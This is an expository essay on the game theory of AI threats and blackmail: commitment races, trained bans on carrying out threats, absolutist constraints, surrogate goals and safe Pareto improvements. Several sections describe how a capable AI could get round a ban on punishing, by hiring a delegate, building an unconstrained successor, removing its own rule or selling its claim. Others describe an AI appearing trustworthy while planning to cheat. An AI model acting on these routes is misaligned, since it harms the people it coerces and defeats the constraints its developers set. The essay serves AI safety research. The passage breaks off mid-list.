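Developers who train a system not to carry out threats want it to back down after a refusal no matter who refused, even if other targets would have paid for fear of the punishment. Such an agent earns nothing from targets that can predict it. When A is wrong about 5% of targets, it gives up 72.5 by always backing down.

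The two kinds of restraint are hard to tell apart by testing. If a simulated target clearly will refuse, a conditionally restrained agent doesn't threaten it. If the target pays, there is no failed threat to carry out. The difference appears only if the target seems likely to pay and then refuses, so developers would have to build targets that mislead the system they are testing.

It isn't obvious that A should punish even then. A misjudged refuser was never going to pay, so the prospect of punishment had no effect on it. Yudkowsky makes this argument in a passage quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"*, a 2025 reader question. He adds a third option to the prisoner's dilemma, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either presses it. You might threaten to press Nuke unless a naive opponent cooperates while you defect. But you would have no reason to press it against a rock,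 which does the same thing whatever you threaten. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent shouldn't give itself the capacity to respond to threats, since it would do better as a rock.

If A could find out after a refusal whether the target was a rock or an ordinary payer who had unexpectedly refused, it could punish only the payers. In the second row of the table, it would then earn 95 instead of 72.5, and it would punish nobody as long as payers kept paying.

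If A spares rocks, payers would notice, and each could save 10 by becoming a rock. The reader who posted the question raises this objection from the threatener's side, arguing that nuking an occasional rock is worthwhile if it convinces the other victims that becoming a rock won't help them. If ten targets in a hundred are rocks and the other 90 pay, punishing the rocks loses A 50 and protects an income of 900.

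A therefore gains by sparing every rock it recognizes if its targets can't change, or if they would never hear how it treated the rocks. If they can change and would hear about it, A has a reason to punish rocks, but only while the remaining targets find it easier to pay than to become rocks themselves.

### Targets who can't predict or bind themselves

Soares has warned people not to expect kindness from an agent that reasons this way, because it cooperates only when doing so gets it more of what it wants. He was responding to the hope that a powerful AI with a goal like making paperclips would leave humanity a few stars, because agents with this kind of decision theory cooperate with each other.

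His illustration is a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the original, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. A functional agent leaves the second box and usually finds the million. In the variant, somebody fills the closed box or leaves it empty without predicting the choice. The same agent then takes both boxes, because its choice has no bearing on what is in the closed one. It likewise defects against an opponent that cooperates whatever the agent does.

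The agent keeps a bargain only if your decision to trust it depended on whether it would keep it. Most people can't examine an AI closely enough for their trust to depend on this. They find it fairly convincing and take a chance, as they would have done with an AI that was going to cheat them. An AI that would keep the bargain has a reason to make its reasoning easy to read, but one that wouldn't has an even stronger reason to look as though it would.

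Soares was writing mainly about promises, but a modified version of the argument applies to threats. If B would give the same answer whether or not A is really willing to punish, A gets nothing more from B by being willing to do so. A can bluff, and if B refuses, backing down leaves A 5 better off than punishing.

| Target | What a policy-choosing A does |
|---|---|
| Refuses, and A can tell | Leaves it alone |
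| Refuses, but A expects it to pay | Threatens it, then may punish |
| Pays only if it can see that A would punish | Threatens it and means it |
| Pays on a guess about A | Threatens it and may be bluffing |

Most people belong in the bottom row. They can't read a neural network, and few could reliably commit to refusing, so they lose 10 whenever A demands it. If one of them unexpectedly refuses, A has no reason to punish them unless another potential target can predict A or will hear about it later. A government with a known policy of refusing ransoms is in a better position.

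Soares also considers people who hope to threaten a powerful AI into sparing them. He argues that a threat would move an agent of this kind only if you could see that it never gives in and would still spend your resources on punishing it. If you make the threat because it might work, the agent has no reason to yield, and yielding would invite threats from everyone else. So this way of choosing protects the AI from people's threats much better than it protects people from the AI's. Unconditional restraint would matter most to targets who can't make it unprofitable to threaten them.

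### Predictable targets under the three tests

Conditional restraint is easily coherent, since A needs only an ordinary utility function and the habit of choosing policies. To get unconditional restraint, developers could add a dislike of punishing, as in the endless series of targets. When A is wrong about 5% of targets, it earns 72.5 from its threats and punishes 4.5 times, so it would give up threatening if its dislike were worth more than about 16 per punishment. When A is wrong about 1% of targets, the dislike has to exceed 105. If A is never wrong, no dislike is large enough, because A expects never to punish anyone. An agent that predicts well enough could therefore hate hurting people and still profit from blackmail. To prevent this, developers would have to make the agent averse to threatening people or to being the kind of agent that would punish.

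The decision theory itself is less settled. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Soares and Ben Levinstein, bases it on the idea that if the same mathematical function runs in several places, its results must match for logical rather than causal reasons. To choose, an agent has to suppose that its function gives an output it doesn't in fact give, which is a mathematical falsehood. Schwarz points out that there are no good models of how to do that, and that in ordinary logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out what depends on an agent's algorithm as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An agent could therefore be clear about its goals and still be wrong about whether a target's answer depends on its willingness to punish.

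The convergent pressure against restraint is stronger with predictable targets than in a single crisis, where an act-by-act chooser's incentive reverses after a refusal. A policy chooser whose targets can predict it has the same reason to punish before and after a refusal, whatever its goal, so its situation is more like that of an agent facing a shutdown button. Agents that choose act by act also have a reason to become more like policy choosers, since they would give something up for devices that bind them. But if every target refuses and A can tell, A gains nothing from threats, and an agent that would otherwise punish has no reason to object to a ban.

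Whether a trained ban on carrying out threats would last is again a matter of theory. Once a target has refused, careful reasoning supports the ban in a system that chooses act by act. It works against the ban in a system that chooses policies, because punishing refusals is part of a policy that benefits the system. Developers who could influence how a system makes decisions, which Finnveden thinks may be easier than making it corrigible, would therefore face a tradeoff. A system that chooses act by act gives in to blackmail and, unless it has found a way to bind itself, backs down when its own threats fail. A system that chooses policies is much harder to blackmail but has a standing reason to carry out its threats.

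## Two agents racing to commit first

The baron's blackmail works because he chooses his tactic first and the countess then responds. If she had already committed never to pay, and he had known this, he would have left her alone. So each of them wants to commit before learning what the other will do. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents in this position can race into commitments that are disastrous for both.

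He uses "consequentialist" narrowly, for an agent that chooses its acts entirely by their expected consequences and gives no weight to history, such as whether someone's malice put it in its current position. He calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who will probably give in and not retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up, so they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. In Chicken, two drivers steer at each other and the one who swerves loses. If both drivers are narrow consequentialists, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins.

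Being first depends more on what an agent knows than on when it acts. An agent is too late once it has learned, or worked out, what the other side is committed to doing, because it will then adapt to that. Updateless agents avoid this by sticking to the policy their earlier beliefs recommended. Kokotajlo notes that they still adapt to anything they already believed at that point. If an agent believed then that bullies had committed to punishing it for refusing, its best policy was to give in.

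### When both have committed

In the game from the first section, A can commit to punishing refusals and B can commit to refusing. Each cell gives A's result, then B's.

| | B hasn't bound itself | B has bound itself to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| A hasn't bound itself | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A has bound itself to punish | +10, −10 | −5, −30 |

Suppose A has to decide whether to bind itself before it knows anything about B, and thinks there is a chance q that B has bound itself. Binding is worth 10 − 15q to A, so A does it if q is below 2/3. B has to decide too, and thinks there is a chance r that a would-be threatener will notice its commitment in time and leave B alone. Against a threatener who is bound, B loses 30(1 − r) on average if it binds itself and 10 if it doesn't, so it binds itself if r is above 2/3.

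If A puts q at 1/2 and B puts r at 4/5, A expects to gain 2.5 and B expects to lose 6 instead of 10, so both bind themselves, and A punishes B. Neither has reasoned badly. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), warns against arguing that very capable AIs won't fight because fighting always leaves both sides worse off than some deal would have. A policy that turns out badly for everyone can still have been each side's best choice beforehand.

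In Kokotajlo's example of a collision, two AIs that both mean well by their own standards modify themselves early on to resist and heavily punish bullying. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain. The two formulas often disagree. When the AIs meet years later, each sees the other as a bully, and they end up in all-out war.

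Kokotajlo argues that even clever agents may commit too soon, because the pressure to commit early can make them act while they are less wise than they will become. Everyone would be better off if they all studied the problem first, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the rest. He also doesn't think that adding conditions to a commitment removes the pressure, because the agent must still work out which exceptions to include. While it is thinking, it may realise that some bully will threaten it whatever it does, and make an exception for the bully.

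Human societies see fairly few ruinous threats, but people can't rewrite their own brains to make revenge automatic, whereas an AI that can alter its code might be able to. Kokotajlo argues that people should put more thought into preventing war because so much is at stake, without claiming that war is the likely result.

### Refusing just often enough

Yudkowsky answered that commitment races happen only between agents who act foolishly when they meet somebody who claims to be committed. Suppose he and another agent can split 10 units if they agree and get nothing if they don't. He thinks 5 each is fair, but the other agent demands 6. He would agree slightly less than 5/6 of the time. The other agent would then get slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 5. This is true even if the other agent committed first.

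| Demand | Yudkowsky agrees just under | Demander expects just under | Yudkowsky expects about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | every time | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 5/6 of the time | 5 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 5/8 of the time | 5 | 1.3 |
| 9 | 5/9 of the time | 5 | 0.6 |

Refusing every unfair demand would also remove the reason for making one, but it would leave him with nothing whenever someone made one anyway. The probabilistic rule suits honest disagreement much better, because if the other agent sincerely believes that 6 is its fair share, the deal still goes through five times in six. Kokotajlo's two AIs, with their slightly different formulas, would face a small chance of a failed deal instead of certain war.

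Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies the rule to threats. In its version of Chicken, each driver gets −100 in a crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. The drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2. If one commits to driving straight instead, the other driver, following the rule, swerves 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages 1.85, less than from the coin toss. The driver following the rule averages about −4, compared with −100 for never swerving.

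The rule works much less well for B, which has to keep its chance of paying below one in three, as in the last section. If A has bound itself to punish, a B that pays just under a third of the time loses about 23 on average, compared with 30 if it always refused and 10 if it always paid. If A lost 30 instead of 5 by punishing, B could pay almost three quarters of the time and would lose about 15 on average. The rule works best when carrying out the threat is ruinous for the threatener, as a crash is in Chicken.

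Samin's readers also pointed out that an agent has to tell threats from facts of nature, since nobody refuses to swerve for a falling boulder. That gives a threatener a reason to disguise its threat as a fact of nature, or to send a subordinate who has no authority to negotiate. Samin would swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that somebody put there to make him swerve. He would also pay his rent, because a landlord evicts people who don't pay in order to find tenants who will. Schelling would call the prospect of eviction a warning, not a threat. These distinctions help only if the target can find out why the danger exists.

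Repeated offers are another problem. A demander that asks for 9 gets it five times in nine, and if it can propose an even split whenever it is refused, it averages about 7.2. The target could refuse to reopen talks, but then it would also turn away people who had learned something new and honestly wanted to offer more. One reader asked for a precise form of the decision theory from which the rule could be derived. Another recalled Yudkowsky saying this was still an open problem.

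### The threatener can reason the same way

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* begins with a defence in which a civilisation locks itself into refusing threats before it simulates a hostile superintelligence, so that the superintelligence gains nothing by threatening it. The post then concedes that this defence is incomplete unless it deals with commitment races, in which the other side may have locked itself in too.

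DiGiovanni makes this objection to the fair-share rule. Committing to a fair demand, and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness, works if nearly everyone does the same, or if the other agent looks at your policy and picks its best response. But you chose your policy without responding to the other agent's, to avoid being exploited, and the other agent may have done the same. B's probabilistic refusals deter only a threatener who takes them into account. If the threatener committed itself beforehand, B is punished two times in three.

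In Parfit's island example, an enslaved islander frees himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Parfit remarks that the master foolishly neglected to threaten that he would ignore any such change. If the master had made that threat and the islander had known it, ignoring threats would have got them both killed.

Martín Soto, who has done research on updateless agents, argued in an exchange with Yudkowsky that agents could also compete over what counts as fair. A threatener could check what the target considers fair and punish it more the further that is from the threatener's own idea of fairness. A target that responds to incentives would then adopt the threatener's idea. Yudkowsky answered that he expects sufficiently smart agents to play in a way that never rewards an opponent for trying to be more sophisticated. Against an opponent foolish enough to try, he would refuse any offer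 that left him less than 9 of the 10, and that would be the opponent's bad luck. Soto replied that it would be the refuser's bad luck too, since he would lose the 1 he could have had. Soto could see why the policy appeals to Yudkowsky, but not why most superintelligences should share it.

So anyone who predicts that threats will disappear has to explain why targets' commitments would prevail over threateners'. A commenter from the Center on Long-Term Risk, replying to Samin, suggested that targets might cooperate with each other, but added that other asymmetries might favour threateners. DiGiovanni expects hawkish demands to be unusual, because more kinds of agent will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, but he doesn't think this holds for every possible set of values. Third parties can matter too. Kokotajlo points out that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative,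 yet kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it.

The stakes can also break the symmetry. In the game, A binds itself if it thinks there is more than a 1/3 chance that B will give way, while B needs more than a 2/3 chance that A will, because A has less to lose in a collision. If A lost 30 by punishing, it would need more than a 3/4 chance, and B would be more willing to bind itself than A.

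Yudkowsky has also suggested that agents who disagree about fairness could retreat in steps. Starting from what it considers a fair split of 100 each, each side would offer outcomes that are worse for itself and slightly worse for the other, such as 98 and 99, then 96 and 98, until the two lists meet. Neither side gains by exaggerating its claim, and both avoid a fight. DiGiovanni finds such proposals promising but imagines a misaligned AI, Clippy, that is confident its rival Friendly will back down without this procedure. Clippy declines to take part because it expects Friendly to demand more once both are safe from the worst outcome. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded otherwise. Researchers studying safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the rules of a conflict that leave nobody worse off, try to address such problems.

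Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubts that anyone knows a general solution. He had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 and had seen others get stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had said what he would do in one particular game, but Dai couldn't see how to turn that into even an informal theory of choice. Dai thought it just as plausible that the solution is everyone trying to win the race as cleverly as they can, or a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve. He said he had been describing what a solution must look like, without claiming to have one.

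### Staying ignorant or learning more

Soto thinks the difficulty comes from a trade-off between learning and bargaining power. An agent that learns what the other side will do can respond sensibly and avoid a collision, but the other side can exploit this if it knows the agent will respond. Thinking hard about what the other side is likely to do can have the same effect as watching it, so an agent may have a reason to stop thinking and commit.

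Suppose half of all targets in the game have committed to refuse before they know anything about A. If A commits without looking, it earns 2.5 per target on average. If it first checks which targets have committed and threatens only the others, it earns 5. But if targets can tell that A looks first, committing to refuse protects them, so more of them will do it. Once more than three quarters have, A earns less by looking than the 2.5 it would have earned by committing blindly, and if all have, it earns nothing.

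An agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything and then choosing which facts to use, because that choice will depend on everything it has learned. Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents need not fear information, since they react to each new fact as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto accepted this but replied that the earlier self still has to decide which facts its later acts may depend on, and he sees no way to do this that is right whatever the agent believes. Agents that start from different beliefs will decide differently, and may end up in conflict.

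DiGiovanni reaches the same conclusion. Updatelessness may save agents from foolish commitments, such as one that overlooks a good way of splitting the gains. But two updateless agents that both refuse to be influenced by each other's demands are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each drives straight if its prior beliefs make it confident enough that the other will swerve, and the two may have started with different beliefs. Even agents with the same decision theory can model the situation differently or notice different evidence.

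Greater intelligence may not help much either. Soto compares the problem to playing Go against a copy of yourself, which doesn't get easier as you improve. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a little more than their share.

It is unclear whether selection would favour agents that commit early. Soto compares them to gamblers who stake everything on bets with good odds, winning enormously in a few possible worlds and being ruined in the others. Agents that keep learning may therefore last longer, but they may also lose most of what they own to bullies.

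### Consequentialism as a "repulsor state"

In a later discussion of his post, Kokotajlo wrote that commitment races make consequentialism a "repulsor state", one that agents tend to move away from. Bullies gain to the extent that their victims are narrow consequentialists who will give in. An agent that sees this benefits from becoming something else, such as an agent that refuses to be exploited whatever the consequences. Kokotajlo imagines giving an ordinary maximizer a classifier that rules out any plan that would amount to being exploited. The more agents have defences like this, the less bullies gain. A bully would waste resources on fights, and the other agents might gang up on it.

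He adds that real agents don't start out as narrow consequentialists unless somebody builds them that way. People inherit some defences against exploitation, such as anger and ideas of fairness, from evolution and culture. AIs may acquire similar defences during development.

If he is right, the argument for calling a disposition anti-natural has to change. Yudkowsky's comparison with arithmetic suggests that a general method of reasoning about outcomes will wear away any trained exception to it. But in a commitment race, an agent using that method has reason to acquire an exception. So a disposition isn't anti-natural merely because it sometimes requires an act with worse consequences than the alternative. An agent that chooses policies by their outcomes is also still a consequentialist in the broader sense.

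This doesn't help restraint much, however. Kokotajlo identifies what agents move away from, but not what they become. An agent that expects to receive threats gains by becoming a refuser. An agent that expects to make them may gain by becoming a punisher, which also means ignoring the consequences when it has to act. In a single encounter, the narrow consequentialist backs down after a refusal, so an agent that abandons narrow consequentialism may lose its restraint too. Refusers make restraint more attractive only by making threats unprofitable, and in the game that requires more than two thirds of targets to be refusers.

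Another participant objected that exploiters can adopt a rule against compromise for the same reasons that targets adopt one against giving in. Kokotajlo agreed that an agent that can't be exploited can still get hurt. He remained optimistic on balance, because people handle these situations tolerably well and he expects capable AIs to do better. Dai was less hopeful because he thinks that people are bad at resisting threats, even empty ones, and that AIs that learn from people or defer to them might inherit this weakness.

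### Racing agents under the three tests

Restraint is coherent here, but so is committing to punish targets that refuse. Two updateless agents with the same goal can choose different policies if one believes that 70% of targets have committed to refusing and the other believes that 60% have. The first expects to lose 0.5 per threat and makes none. The second expects to gain 1 per threat and commits to punishing those that refuse. Updateless decision theory doesn't specify at what stage of its learning an agent should fix its beliefs, so it can't determine which of the two is right.

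The convergent pressure to carry out threats therefore depends on beliefs about others, whereas an agent that wants to bring coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever other agents believe. Whether it has a reason to carry out threats depends mainly on how many targets committed to refusing without waiting to see what it would do. If its threats lose money because most targets refuse, nearly any goal gives it a reason to stop making them. But if targets refuse only because they expect it to notice and leave them alone, it has a reason not to notice.

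It also matters whether the agent thinks others reason as it does. Suppose it expects to be in A's position half the time and B's the other half, and believes everyone it meets will choose the same policy it does. If they all threaten and all pay, it averages 0, the same as if nobody made threats. If one target in ten refuses anyway, the average falls to −1.75, so it would prefer a policy of making no threats. But if it thinks others choose independently, it compares 10 − 15q with 0, as before. DiGiovanni questions whether capable agents will converge on the same way of deciding, which also puts this argument for restraint in doubt.

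Yudkowsky expects corrigibility to break at high levels of capability, but an agent worried about a commitment race has a reason to abandon trained restraint earlier, as soon as it understands the advantage of committing first and perhaps before it has thought carefully about collisions. On the other hand, training happens before the system knows its rivals, so restraint that is hard to remove could itself act as an early commitment. It would prevent the collision in the table, since a restrained A backs down and both sides get 0, but it would also give up the 10 from every target who would have paid. An updateless agent would keep to it only if its earlier beliefs made collisions look likely enough to justify that loss, and developers would have some influence over those beliefs too.

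## A ban on carrying out threats and a harmless substitute threat

Restraint can act as an early commitment only if the agent keeps it. A developer might try to ensure this with an absolute rule against punishing. Alternatively, the developer of a likely target might leave threateners unchanged and give them something harmless to threaten instead. Either design is more likely to last if the agent that has it sees no reason, given its own goals, to remove it.

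### A rule that no gain can outweigh

In earlier sections, A's dislike of punishing was finite, so a large enough demand could outweigh it. No demand can outweigh an absolute constraint. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) represents such a constraint by giving each act two scores. The first, its deontic weight, measures how far the act upholds the agent's duties, and the second is its ordinary value. The agent compares acts by the first score and uses the second only to break ties. If punishing a refusal scores −1 on duty and backing down scores 0, A backs down once B refuses, whether the demand was for 10 or for ten million.

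Risk complicates this, because almost every act carries some chance of breaking a duty. Driving to the supermarket might kill someone, so an agent that avoided every such risk would never drive. Barrington therefore has the agent round its expected duty score before comparing acts, so that very small risks count as zero.

In the game, rounding makes some threats permissible again. Suppose A rounds to the nearest tenth and can sign a contract that will force it to punish refusals. If a share q of the targets it threatens refuse, signing scores −q on duty. A won't sign if q is above 5%, but below that the score rounds to zero and A signs, because the contract brings in more than 9.25 per demand. If A predicts well and threatens only the targets it expects to give in, it can keep q below 5% even when nine in ten targets refuse every threat. If it misjudges one target in 200, only about 4.3%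 of those it threatens will refuse. Out of a thousand targets, it threatens 104 and punishes four or five, yet each risk rounds to zero. Barrington recognizes the danger of splitting a large risk into small ones, and suggests that the agent round more finely as it takes more risks.

A policy chooser that applied the rule to whole policies could get the same result without a contract, since "punish anyone who refuses" also scores close to zero when refusals are rare. To prevent this, developers would have to apply the rule to each act.

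A dislike of punishing worth 185 would also stop A from signing when more than 5% of targets refuse. But if the demand rose to 10,000, and the punishment were severe enough to make people pay, an agent with that dislike would sign even if nine in ten targets refused. The absolutist still wouldn't sign if more than 5% refused. In exchange, it gives up what a believable threat would have won, which is 8.5 per demand if one target in ten refuses.

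Rounding also makes the agent's choices look odd. In Barrington's example, Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is aiming a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is up, pulling the trigger will kill her, and not pulling it will let many other people die. If an empty chamber is up, pulling the trigger will only frighten her. Ronnie shouldn't pull the trigger if he knows the chamber is loaded or if he knows it is empty. But if he doesn't know, the 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, and he should pull it for the chance of saving the others.

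No expected-utility maximizer would choose this way. The usual objection is that agents who do can end up with worse outcomes than they could have had. Barrington replies that being an absolutist means accepting worse outcomes for the sake of a duty.

### Getting someone else to punish

The rule stops A from punishing, but A still wants the 8.5. Barrington expects a system like this to look for loopholes in its duties. One is to pay a delegate who likes punishing 1 per demand, which leaves A with 7.5 without punishing anyone itself. A could also build a successor without the rule, or buy insurance that pays out 6 whenever it punishes someone. With the insurance, punishing would leave A better off by 1, so its threats would be warnings by Schelling's definition, and a ban on carrying out threats wouldn't apply.

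Which loopholes are open depends on what the duty score counts.

| The duty score counts | What A has reason to do |
|---|---|
| Only the act A is choosing now | Remove the rule from itself before the next demand |
| Every punishment A will ever carry out | Keep the rule but hire a delegate |
| Also punishments by anyone A hires, builds or alters | Keep the rule and hire no punishers |
| Every punishment by anyone | Put stopping other people's punishments above all its other goals |

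The third version resembles the condition that a corrigible agent's successors must also shut down on command. Utility indifference did not meet that condition because it compensated the agent for the damage its successors did. The duty score offers no such compensation, so A has its own reason not to build a punisher.

Some people who work on corrigibility argue that the condition about successors isn't the anti-natural part. They call a disposition anti-natural if a ranking of the states the world might end up in can't straightforwardly capture it. Whether machines that nobody can stop are running is a fact about the world, so an agent can rank worlds containing them lower, and it can do the same with punishers it makes. In the sense of "anti-natural" used so far, which concerns where competent reasoning leads, the 7.5 still matters, because an agent good at finding ways around obstacles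 will notice this one.

It is also hard to say who counts as A's delegate. A company that doesn't want to chase its debtors can sell the debts to a collector. A could likewise sell its claim on B to an unrelated firm for 7, without hiring, building or altering anyone, and the firm could then make the threat on its own behalf.

Barrington suggests two ways to train a system to follow a constraint. Developers could penalize the system for taking too much risk even when the risk pays off. For example, they would penalize it for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient's headache went away. Or they could train a maximizer that can act only through a separate vetoer. The maximizer would learn that the vetoer blocks punishments and stop proposing them, so Barrington thinks training wouldn't push it to become an ordinary maximizer. But the maximizer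 would learn just as readily what the vetoer doesn't block, so if the vetoer allowed selling a claim, the maximizer would learn to sell claims.

### Threatening something nobody minds losing

A surrogate goal is an added goal that leads threateners to target something whose loss hurts nobody. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea.

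Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a case in which Bob threatens to kill Alice unless she pays him. Alice alters her goals so that she also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she would hate for the sphere to exist. But if she refuses and Bob carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

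In the game, B's owner instructs B to mind A burning 5 of A's own money exactly as much as the real punishment. A learns of this and threatens to burn the money. B decides whether to pay just as it would under the real threat. If B refuses, A burns the 5 and B's owner loses nothing.

| | Real threat | Substitute threat |
|---|---|---|
| A's result if B pays | +10 | +10 |
| A's result if B refuses and A follows through | −5 | −5 |
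| Owner's result if B pays | −10 | −10 |
| Owner's result if B refuses and A follows through | −30 | 0 |
| A's average if half of targets refuse | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Owners' average if half of targets refuse | −20 | −5 |

A's threats are as profitable as before, so the surrogate goal doesn't deter extortion. Baumann considers this neutrality desirable because threateners have a reason to punish a target for making itself less profitable to threaten, and that punishment would fall on what the target really cares about. The surrogate goal also doesn't require anyone to work out who would have won the original dispute. If B's owner instead offered A a fixed sum to go away, the owner would have to estimate how much A could otherwise have extracted.

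### Equal cost and credibility

A will make the substitute threat only if it works as well as the real one and costs no more to carry out. If the two are equally good for A, it might still make the real threat. B's owner can give A a reason to prefer the substitute by making B slightly less willing to give in to real threats, or by choosing a substitute that costs A slightly less to carry out. If A has to burn only 4, it earns 10 − 14q on average instead of 10 − 15q. But threats then stay profitable until five sevenths of targets refuse, instead of two thirds.

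Threateners also differ in how much they lose by carrying out a threat, and the target may not know the amount. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener who privately knows what it would lose, for example in reputation, by carrying out each kind of threat. Suppose one target in ten refuses and a particular threatener loses only 2 by punishing. It earns 8.8 per demand with real threats and 8.5 by threatening to burn 5, so it makes real threats. It would switch only if it lost less than 2 by carrying out the substitute threat, but that change would also reduce what every other threatener loses when a target refuses.

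Small doubts about B's sincerity matter even more. Let c be the probability A assigns to B really caring about the burned money, and suppose B would otherwise ignore the threat. If one target in ten is stubborn, a real threat earns 8.5.

| A's confidence that B cares (c) | The substitute earns more than the real threat only if it costs A less than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 |
| 99% | 3.8 |
| 95% | 0.3 |
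| 90% | No cost is low enough |

Alice will find it awkward to convince Bob that she cares about the sphere, because once she does, she would rather nobody knew. It is easier to announce the change before she makes it. Baumann hopes that AI systems will be able to check each other's goals by running faithful simulations, or that developers will build in surrogate goals from the start. If Bob doesn't believe Alice, he threatens her life, and she responds as she would have without the surrogate goal.

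The surrogate goal also shouldn't distort Alice's behaviour when nobody is threatening her. Baumann chose an object that hardly ever occurs, but he prefers a goal that becomes active only in response to a threat. Such a goal requires telling threats from ordinary trade, which is also a problem for the ban.

### Who would go back to real threats?

A gains nothing by returning to the real threat as long as B reacts to both threats in the same way. B's owner is more tempted to change how B reacts, because the owner knows that burning the money is harmless and would do better if B refused whenever A threatened to burn it. But if B started refusing more often, A would notice that the substitute had stopped working and go back to the real threat.

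The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, in which insured people take more risks. Its research agenda on the subject argues that others will accept such an arrangement only if taking part doesn't make an agent bargain harder. Even an agent that treats everyone alike might fail this test. It might demand 60% of a resource from everyone because it expects conflict to be harmless, when it would have demanded 50% if it had known that its opponent wouldn't take part. One remedy is to give the agent its surrogate goal before it makes any bargaining decisions, because a failed substitute threat is then a real loss to the agent.

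Once B has the surrogate goal, it minds the burned money and the real punishment equally, at 30 each, so it gains nothing by deleting the goal if A then returns to real threats. But B could protect the burned money as its owner protected the original goal, by adopting a second surrogate goal, such as a dislike of blue paint. Failed threats would then harm nothing that B now cares about. B would then have the same reason to adopt a third. Baumann reports that Yudkowsky rejected the idea of surrogate goals because an agent with such a goal would want to change itself again.

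Baumann doesn't find the objection decisive. Alice could also come to care about keeping her new goals, although he admits that it isn't clear how to arrange this without preventing useful changes. He points out that an updateless agent doesn't need to change its goals. It will treat threats about spheres as seriously as threats to its life if that is the best policy for staying alive. Since it never comes to care about spheres for their own sake, it has no reason to protect them with another surrogate.

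### Agreements between both sides

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a term Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) use in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert with oil under it, and each lets a commission of experts decide what to do. If both demand the desert and send armies, they go to war.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
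|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries agree to send only their leaders, without armies. If both leaders demand the desert, no war follows and each country gets 1. But each commission is rewarded as though that outcome were worth −3. The commissions therefore face the same choices and payoffs as before, and should make the same demands. If each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, war would have followed one time in 16, and the agreement raises each country's average from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds, because the agreement leaves both at least as well off, however the commissions would have played.

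The argument assumes that the commissions ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also assumes that they can't make further commitments or appoint delegates of their own, so delegation could undermine this design as well as the ban. Each country's instruction must also be conditional on the other giving a matching one. If Aliceland sent only its leader unconditionally, Bobbesia could send an army and get 5, leaving Aliceland with −5.

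*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the idea to agents that have already chosen how to bargain. Each agent adds a clause to its strategy that replaces the outcome of a conflict with a less destructive one, provided the other agent has a similar clause. For example, suppose one AI insists on half of a prize, and another insists on 80% and would trigger a doomsday device if refused. With these clauses, they would still fight, but the second AI wouldn't trigger the device.

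Drivers can sell the benefit of avoiding a collision to an outsider. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, consider a game of Chicken in which a crash gives each driver −9 and every other outcome gives the two of them 6 in total. The drivers agree that whenever they would have crashed, they will take one of the other outcomes instead, pay the 24 they gain to an outside investor, and end up with −9 each. Since a crash is still just as bad for them, they have no reason to drive differently. If each would have driven straight one time in six, they would have crashed one time in 36, so the investor's claim is worth 2/3, which the drivers receive in advance and share.

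Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each of seven sizes. Improvements of this kind existed much more often when the players could pay each other, but payments tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use.

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries that hasty commitments, which a commitment race encourages, could rule out these arrangements. A sensible-looking safety rule could also rule them out. If developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve, the AI can no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't possibly consult people. Developers who wanted to stop an AI from deleting its own ban on punishing might well write the same rule, so they would need the exception too.

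### A trial with language models

Oesterheld, Riché, Sondej, Clifton and Conitzer tried to give language models a surrogate goal in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios, each with a normal threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread rumours about his business. In the other version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as spreading the rumours would cost. The model could only give in or refuse, and the researchers sampled its answer 20 times for each scenario.

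They compared four methods:

- a prompt that explains surrogate goals and asks the model to adopt one
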